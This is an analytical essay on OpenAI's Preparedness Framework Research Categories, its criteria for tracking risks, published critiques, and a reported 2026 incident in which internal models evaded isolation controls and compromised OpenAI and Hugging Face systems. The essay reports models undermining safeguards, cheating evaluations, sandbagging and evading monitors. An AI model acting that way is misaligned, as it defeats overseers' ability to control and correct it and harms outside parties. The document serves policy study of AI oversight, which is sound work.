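Four of OpenAI's five Research Categories concern AI models that act with little human direction or work against the people testing and controlling them. The fifth covers nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI gives each category a short definition and a "potential response".

| Category | What the model can do | Potential response |
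|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is enough to bring about a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using tracked capabilities | Make this a Tracked Category |
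| Sandbagging | Respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from its performance in real conditions | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or use a cautious upper estimate |
| Undermining safeguards | Act against the safeguards placed on it, for instance by deception or sabotage | Require safeguards for tracked risks that hold up anyway |

Sandbagging usually means doing badly on a test on purpose, but OpenAI's definition also covers a model that behaves better in a safety test than in ordinary use. For sandbagging and undermining safeguards, OpenAI considers how inclined a model is to do these things (its "propensity") as well as its ability to do them. The thresholds in the Tracked Categories concern only ability or its effects.

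### Two reasons for not tracking them

OpenAI gives two possible reasons for making a capability a Research Category. Either the capability needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct risk but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to each category, though it says its threat models for long-range autonomy and replication are not "sufficiently mature".

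The second reason applies to sandbagging and undermining safeguards. If a model hides its skill in virology, OpenAI may rate it below High and release it without the safeguards it needs, but any deaths would result from the use of that skill. Similarly, a model that sabotages a monitoring system does no severe harm until someone, or the model itself, uses a dangerous ability in a way the system would have caught.

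Both reasons apply to long-range autonomy. A model that can work alone for a week is dangerous if it can break into computers, but harmless if it can only do bookkeeping. Only the first reason applies to replication, because OpenAI's definition of it includes severe harm.

An immature threat model counts against a category on the "plausible" criterion, a lack of rigorous tests counts against it on "measurable", and the absence of direct harm counts against it on "severe". OpenAI applies the "severe" criterion more strictly here than it does to AI self-improvement.

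### Replication counts only if it causes a catastrophe

The usual worry about AI replication is that a model copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, finds a way to pay for them, and can't be switched off. To meet OpenAI's definition, the model must also be able to cause severe harm through crime without using the capabilities OpenAI already tracks.

Taken literally, that leaves very few scenarios, because it rules out hacking, engineered pathogens and self-improvement. The model could still rent servers with money from fraud or blackmail. But fraud would probably take years to add up to severe harm, and the model would have to keep running all that time without hacking.

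The exclusion makes sense as a way to avoid counting the same danger twice. If a model copies itself and then attacks a power grid, the cybersecurity category already covers the attack. But the wording is ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz first took it to mean that the model couldn't use tracked capabilities to replicate, but writes that someone assured him this wasn't the intention. Perhaps the exclusion applies only to how the model causes the harm. In that case, a model that hacked its way onto new servers could still count, but it would have to cause a catastrophe by some other means.

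OpenAI would respond to this capability by starting to track it, but it doesn't say what would trigger the change. If it waits for a model that fits the definition, it will be writing its first thresholds when a model can already cause severe harm by itself, which would defeat the purpose of a policy meant to prepare in advance. It would make more sense to start tracking the category as soon as the threat model is good enough, and OpenAI leaves room for this by saying that the category "could qualify in the future".

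Mowshowitz agrees that replication belongs on the tracked list but wants it added now. For the Critical level, he suggests reusing a line from the 2023 version about a model that can profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. The High level would be the same, except that a human could tell the model which approaches to use. A model would reach either level much sooner than it would meet OpenAI's definition, because neither level requires severe harm.

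### How an untracked capability can still have consequences

Long-range autonomy has no threshold of its own, but it can still add to what OpenAI has to do before a release. Once a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the listed response is a report on safeguards against misalignment. For each plausible way that a misaligned model could cause severe harm, OpenAI would have to establish at least one of five claims:

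- the model can't carry out the task autonomously;
- it consistently applies human values;
- it consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and AI monitors reliably catch harmful actions;
- the system around the model gives it no means of causing the harm.

The condition about Tracked Categories no longer excludes much, since OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and several other models as High. The deciding factor is now long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has not committed to testing for at each release.

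The first claim is also somewhat circular. OpenAI would support it with evaluations of long-range autonomy, a category it doesn't track partly because the threat model is immature. Such evaluations may be good enough to show that a weak model can't act alone, since it would fail even simple tasks, but they are much less reliable for a model that is close to being able to.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman finds the trigger for misalignment safeguards confusing. OpenAI lists them as a requirement for High cybersecurity capability, but he thinks they might apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy. He also points out that OpenAI promises to publish evaluations only for Tracked Categories. So outsiders might never see the autonomy results that determine whether the safeguards are necessary.

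He welcomes the Research Categories, and he finds the new attention to misaligned models inside the company much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version. He worries most that models will undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and that OpenAI has no real plan for this. He says the guidance on misalignment doesn't really consider the possibility. That is a little too harsh, because OpenAI suggests checking its monitors against a model that testers have trained to be adversarial. But OpenAI's listed response applies to a "discovered" capability or propensity, so someone has to notice the problem first.

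### Should OpenAI have tracked them anyway?

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was right to separate autonomy and replication from self-improvement but strongly dislikes that it moved them to research status. He argued in 2025 that autonomy was advancing quickly and cited RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication that had come out the same week. The "measurable" criterion lets OpenAI adopt other people's tests, so RepliBench is evidence that replication was at least partly measurable. That evidence isn't decisive, because testing whether a model can copy itself doesn't show whether the copies could cause severe harm.

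He argues more broadly that a risk remains even if nobody can quantify it. He wants OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for every Research Category, judge models against them qualitatively, and treat a model as High if it suspects the model might be. OpenAI has taken similar precautions in biology and cybersecurity, and the same approach would work for autonomy.

It would work less well for sandbagging. No test can completely rule out that a model is holding back, so a cautious company would have to rate every model High. Mowshowitz more or less accepts this, since he thinks OpenAI should always assume possible sandbagging. But if every model is rated High, the rating becomes a standing rule, and OpenAI's "conservative upper bound" is already close to one. Mowshowitz worries that the bound will be too low exactly when it matters.

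He also asks why OpenAI would consider releasing a highly capable model that is trying to undermine its safeguards. He thinks extra controls on an untrustworthy model are reasonable as an additional layer of defence, but not as the main plan. His objection is strong if the model attempts sabotage unprompted, but weaker if it can sabotage a safeguard only when a tester tells it to, because most very capable models will probably have that ability. OpenAI lists the same response for both cases and would do better to separate them.

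### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI got evidence bearing on these decisions from its own models, first from one it had trained for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

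A more serious case followed from internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July several models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company. Most of the activity came from an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

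| Category | Did the incident demonstrate it? |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Largely: the models attacked a real company over several days without human direction |
| Undermining safeguards | Yes: they got around controls meant to contain them |
| Sandbagging | Not in the usual sense: they were trying to cheat their way to better results |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | No: they relied on hacking, and the harm was nowhere near severe |

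OpenAI had warned of this danger in version 2, 15 months before the incident. Beside the High threshold for cybersecurity, it wrote that models that combine long-range autonomy with the ability to bypass technical safeguards, such as isolation and monitoring, could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". But it had put autonomy in a category with no required tests.

Tracking autonomy probably wouldn't have prevented the incident by itself. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and these models were still in testing. OpenAI can apply the framework earlier if it forecasts severe risk during development, but that depends on a good forecast. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated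 what the model could do. Regular tests of autonomy might have corrected that estimate.

Staff also missed a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A better list of tracked capabilities wouldn't have prevented this mistake, though a threshold for autonomy might have given the staff a clearer reason to take the alert seriously.

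OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were becoming capable enough that "real loss of control" could occur. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It began requiring its new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward). This rule depends on a model's general capability, so OpenAI can apply it without first deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold for autonomy.

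OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would cover the stage where the July incident exposed a gap. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was also describing alignment tests and close monitoring as part of internal deployment.

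### The loss-of-control tiers

Two months before the incident, OpenAI had covered much of this subject in its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls, or does something on its own that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

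| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Deception and awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection across a variety of evaluation methods |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

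OpenAI says these tiers "remain exploratory", except where the risk relates to self-improvement, and may change substantially. They combine capabilities that version 2 separates. Tier 1 examples include sandbagging, in which a model subtly underperforms when instructed to. Tier 2 examples include exploiting gaps in monitoring, and Tier 3 examples include gaining resources despite active countermeasures.

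Each tier describes both skill and deception, so a model can fall between tiers. A model that works as well as a human expert but is poor at deception is too skilled for Tier 1 and not deceptive enough for Tier 2. GPT-6 Astra might also fall between the two, since it evaded OpenAI's monitors only some of the time and Tier 2 requires a model to do so reliably.

The legal document improves on the Research Categories in one way, by covering some models that OpenAI uses only internally, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The July incident fits the definition of loss of control, because the models evaded their developer's controls. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the incident came close to the document's harm threshold.

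### Which criterion still fails?

In 2025, OpenAI cited both the "plausible" and "measurable" criteria as obstacles to tracking autonomy. Plausibility is no longer much of an obstacle. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed loss-of-control scenarios among the risks that could be catastrophic. A month later, OpenAI's models carried out most of the steps in such a scenario. The outcome fell far short of severe harm, but the "plausible" criterion requires only a causal pathway to such harm.

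Long-range autonomy also meets the other criteria reasonably well if a model is highly capable in cybersecurity. An autonomous attack on critical infrastructure could cause severe harm that people would feel immediately. Software could already spread without human direction in 2021, as NotPetya did in 2017, but it couldn't plan a new attack when the first one failed.

On the remaining criterion, measurability, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote in a review of OpenAI's June proposal that metrics for loss of control did not yet exist. OpenAI's work after the incident shows why such metrics are difficult to create. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. A low score in one setting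 is therefore weak evidence about another. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still described shortcomings in each of its methods, including fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

"Measurable" is still the obstacle, but OpenAI now needs to measure something different. In 2025, the open question was whether a model could carry out a long attack alone. The July incident largely settled that, and the harder question now is how likely a model is to do so without being asked. But the criterion requires only capability tests, and OpenAI and outside testers already run multi-stage cybersecurity evaluations. Read literally, the criterion no longer gives OpenAI a good reason to leave long-range autonomy off the tracked list.

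| Category | Main obstacle in April 2025 | Main obstacle in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Plausible and measurable | Measurable, if tests must cover propensity; otherwise probably none |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Plausible and measurable | The same, because so few scenarios fit the definition |
| Sandbagging | Severe | Severe |
| Undermining safeguards | Severe | Severe |

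Sandbagging and undermining safeguards cause harm through other capabilities, so on a strict reading of "severe" they can never meet that criterion, however dangerous they become or however much the tests for them improve. OpenAI says Research Categories may become Tracked Categories, but these two could do so only if OpenAI read "severe" as loosely as it does for self-improvement.

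## How much the criteria decide and how much judgment decides

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI cites individual criteria to explain only one of its decisions, calling AI self-improvement a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. It doesn't explain how each criterion applies to the other categories.

The table below compares all nine categories. "Stated by OpenAI" means OpenAI named the criterion when explaining its decision and treated it as met. The other entries are inferences from OpenAI's documents and from evidence up to December 2026. "Arguable" means the category meets the criterion on one reasonable reading but not on another. Each category is judged by its strongest threat model, because one risk that meets the criteria is enough to qualify the whole area.

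| Category | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical (Tracked) | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met |
| Cybersecurity (Tracked) | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met |
| AI self-improvement (Tracked) | Stated by OpenAI | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Stated by OpenAI | Stated by OpenAI |
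| Persuasion (removed) | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable |
| Nuclear and radiological (Research) | Inferred: met | Inferred: not met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met |
| Long-range autonomy (Research) | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: met |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (Research) | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable |
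| Sandbagging (Research) | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable |
| Undermining safeguards (Research) | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: arguable | Inferred: met | Inferred: arguable |

Applying the five criteria to nine categories gives 45 entries, and OpenAI named the criterion in only three of them. A looser count would add a few, such as severity for biological weapons, since OpenAI writes that a new agent could cause millions of deaths. Only one entry shows a category clearly failing a criterion, yet OpenAI left six of the nine categories untracked.

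### What each criterion excludes

All nine categories meet the "net new" criterion, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI tracks only some of them. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards meet it almost by definition, because neither risk would exist without AI models. Most of the others meet it because a change in scale, actor or cost is enough. The criterion may still have excluded candidates that OpenAI never mentioned, such as help with ordinary explosives, which people could already make in 2021.

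The "plausible" criterion also excludes almost nothing. No category clearly fails it. Three are doubtful, either because very few scenarios fit OpenAI's definition or because the category causes harm only through some other capability.

OpenAI applies the "severe" criterion more loosely to self-improvement than to sandbagging and undermining safeguards. All three lead to deaths only through other capabilities, so they should all meet the criterion or all fail it. OpenAI may have separated them for good reasons unrelated to severity.

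OpenAI is also lenient about self-improvement on the last criterion, where it accepted "potentially irremediable" as enough. By that standard persuasion might pass too, since people who believe a false message may not want it corrected.

The "measurable" criterion comes closest to separating the tracked categories from the rest. Nuclear weapons, the only clear failure, fails on this criterion, and OpenAI also gave immature tests or threat models as its reason for not tracking long-range autonomy and replication. But whether a category is measurable is arguable for seven of the nine, including two that OpenAI tracks. The criterion therefore separates the categories only if someone decides how closely a test must match the danger, and OpenAI has not published a standard for that.

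### Could one consistent reading produce OpenAI's list?

The number of categories that qualify depends heavily on how one treats the arguable entries.

| How the arguable entries count | Categories that qualify |
|---|---|
| As failures | Cybersecurity |
| As passes | All except nuclear and radiological |
| As passes for "measurable" and "severe", as failures for the rest | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy |

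The last reading comes closest to OpenAI's list. In April 2025, OpenAI's threat model for long-range autonomy was still immature, so "plausible" was arguable for that category too. If the category failed that criterion, the same reading would have produced exactly the three categories that OpenAI tracks. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company could have made all its decisions by applying the test consistently.

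But this is weak evidence that OpenAI did so, because the reading was chosen to fit the result and OpenAI has never said that it is stricter about some criteria than others. The reading also relies on OpenAI's claim that an acceleration of AI research would be irremediable. If that entry were arguable, as the evidence suggests, self-improvement would drop off the list.

The same reading now favours tracking long-range autonomy, which has the same entries as biological and chemical weapons in every column. The change since 2025 is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models carried out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI says in version 2 that it reviews and updates Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and the incident surely counts.

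### What OpenAI has not published

A short box in version 2 covers OpenAI's changes to its categories, including self-improvement and the rest of the old autonomy category, nuclear and radiological weapons, and persuasion. OpenAI doesn't explain there why biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity meet the criteria, presumably because it had tracked them since 2023 and saw no need to defend them. It gives no scores for any criterion and doesn't explain how it would settle a borderline case.

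OpenAI also doesn't list the candidates it rejected. It writes that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm, which suggests that it considered others, but it discusses only persuasion and the five Research Categories. Outsiders can't tell whether it applied its criteria to large-scale fraud or autonomous weapons, for example, or what the result was.

All three Tracked Categories come from the 2023 list, either whole or as part of a broader category. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards were new as separate categories, but OpenAI added them only as research topics. OpenAI's one published application of the criteria therefore narrowed the old list without adding a new subject to it. The 2023 list may already have been good, or OpenAI may have started with its existing categories and asked which ones to keep, rather than searching widely for risks that met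 the criteria.

No outside body had to approve OpenAI's choice of categories. OpenAI consults outsiders when it assesses risks, but it doesn't report what they said about that choice. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may ask for independent opinions on the evidence it receives, but isn't required to.

Some of the missing record probably exists inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. It isn't clear that they can also request the reasons for choosing a category. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but it would be hard to show that leaving a category untracked is a violation, because under the framework OpenAI "may decide" to track it.

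### The case against the test as a whole

The most detailed academic criticism is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, from September 2025. It compares OpenAI's categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,600 risks that researchers collected from earlier publications and sorted into 24 groups. By the paper's count, OpenAI prioritizes risks for evaluation in only three groups, and covers only some of the risks in those groups. For example, in the group that includes weapons and cyberattacks, version 2 doesn't call for tests of whether a model can help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

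The figure of three out of 24 makes OpenAI's coverage look worse than it is. The MIT groups include unfair discrimination, exposure to toxic content, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. These may matter a great deal, but OpenAI wrote this policy only for severe harm. A fairer comparison would leave out the groups that couldn't plausibly cause harm on that scale. The groups also differ in breadth. Biological weapons and cyberattacks share one group, while misinformation and discrimination are spread over several.

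The paper has a stronger argument about the criteria themselves. It says OpenAI needs to improve them because a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. This is clearly true, but it is a weak objection to "net new". If people can already cause the same harm as easily without frontier AI, holding back a model would prevent little of it. The objection is stronger against the other two criteria, which can exclude a grave risk because nobody can test for it, or because its harm is slow and people could in principle fix it.

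The paper also points out that AI risks interact, potentially with catastrophic results. A test that OpenAI applies to one capability at a time could miss two capabilities that are tolerable separately but dangerous together. OpenAI partly allows for this by warning in its cybersecurity category about models that are also highly autonomous, and by including in its Research Categories abilities that could weaken other safeguards. But it has no general procedure for assessing combinations of capabilities.

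The paper's title refers to a different argument, based on affordance theory, which examines what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. The paper classifies each provision by whether the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. A demand, in this scheme, is something that people can't work around. The paper finds no demands, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could meet that standard, so the finding is a good argument for regulation but doesn't help to distinguish a good company policy from a bad one.

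Two of the paper's other claims need correcting. It says that OpenAI encourages releasing models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because version 2 drops the low and medium levels. But the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to release medium-risk models, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The paper also says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees safety decisions. It relies on a May 2024 announcement, but Altman left the committee that September.

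Few researchers had examined the test by then. According to the paper, four earlier studies covered only the 2023 version, and a fifth warned that it might underrepresent the April 2025 text, which was published shortly before that study. The paper recommends that OpenAI evaluate many more risks, act at a lower threshold, and guarantee the SAG more resources, independence and time.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, Zach Stein-Perlman has little objection to the shorter list. He thinks removing persuasion "seems right", though manipulation and deception somewhat worry him, and he is glad that OpenAI dropped the line for unknown unknowns, which he thinks never made sense and which he says OpenAI ignored. He objects mainly to how OpenAI handles a category once it is on the list. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't say how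 sure it has to be that they work. He also can't tell whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it helps 0.01% of novices make a weapon or only if it helps all of them.

If he is right, adding categories would achieve little, because OpenAI would have almost as much freedom with a tracked risk as with an untracked one. He advises readers to think of the company as "doing whatever leadership wants". OpenAI's conduct since then is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. The company restricted work on Astra even though this greatly hurt its research, which would have been unlikely if the policy had no effect on its decisions. But its leadership also decided how much of the work had to stop.

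Stein-Perlman notes one change that makes OpenAI less accountable on paper. In 2023, the company promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but he says it ignored this commitment. In version 2, outsiders test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides a release warrants it. He calls this "weaker but more honest".

### The case for it

Explicit criteria let critics check OpenAI's choice of categories against its stated reasons. Before April 2025, critics of the list could only say that they would have chosen differently. They can now argue that OpenAI applied "severe" differently to two categories, or that long-range autonomy now meets the criteria. Academic critics can also object to particular criteria, as the 2025 paper does. This is progress, even though OpenAI has no obligation to respond.

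A short list also lets OpenAI concentrate its effort. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the new version of the framework brought a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Tracking a category takes specialists and repeated testing. If OpenAI tracked 24 groups of risks, it would probably do much of the work badly, and staff might start to treat the reports as paperwork.

This argument justifies a short list, but not necessarily a list of three. Some categories also create much less work than others. Self-improvement added little to what OpenAI already had to do for GPT-6.2 Astra, and long-range autonomy might also add little, since OpenAI and outside testers already run long cybersecurity evaluations.

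The other main defence of discretion is that the science is too new for rigid rules. In its 2026 legal document, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is meant to "advance the science of managing severe risks" and to reflect practices that are still changing. A fixed formula might leave a company stuck with a bad test or an outdated category. Discretion has also sometimes made OpenAI more careful, as in its precautionary High ratings.

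OpenAI could keep its discretion and still publish a few sentences on how well each category meets each criterion, including the candidates it rejected. It has already done most of this for self-improvement in a single paragraph. Some details about weapons would have to stay private, but explaining why fraud was left out, for example, would give criminals little help. Without such explanations, the criteria are a weaker check on OpenAI the more discretion it has.

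### The revision announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment. It also wanted the text to take better account of what future models can do and the settings they work in. It gave no date for the changes and did not mention the criteria or any change to the categories. It said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but did not specify whether they would help decide which risks to track.

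Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says the document being rewritten mostly dates back to 2023. Its basic structure does, but the five criteria were only 16 months old. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved, not just a reaction to the breach.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no newer version of the framework, and the April 2025 text (version 2) seems to have remained in use. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it stated the threshold in almost the same words as version 2, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in the same three Tracked Categories.

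OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, is separate from the Preparedness Framework despite its similar name. It explains how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. These reports could supply evidence for moving a Research Category onto the tracked list.

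OpenAI also promised in version 2 to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. It may have done one and decided to change nothing. It didn't promise to publish the result, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI carefully decided to keep the list or never reconsidered it.

The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August gives some idea of where the revision might lead. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

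This rule leaves much less to judgment than the five criteria do. It has a deadline and a default action, and doubt leads to more caution. It also applies whether or not a risk has qualified for tracking. If OpenAI builds the new version around rules like this, the choice of categories may matter less for training and internal testing. It would still matter for misuse after release, where safeguards have to address particular dangers, such as help with a pathogen.

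It is also somewhat unclear who will apply the test in future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that OpenAI denies a Financial Times report that it disbanded the Preparedness team, but the newspaper has not withdrawn the report. In both accounts, senior staff lead the work by subject. OpenAI's spokesperson said that cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, which are the three Tracked Categories, have their own research leaders, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The spokesperson didn't say who is responsible for the Research Categories or for finding risks that are on neither list.
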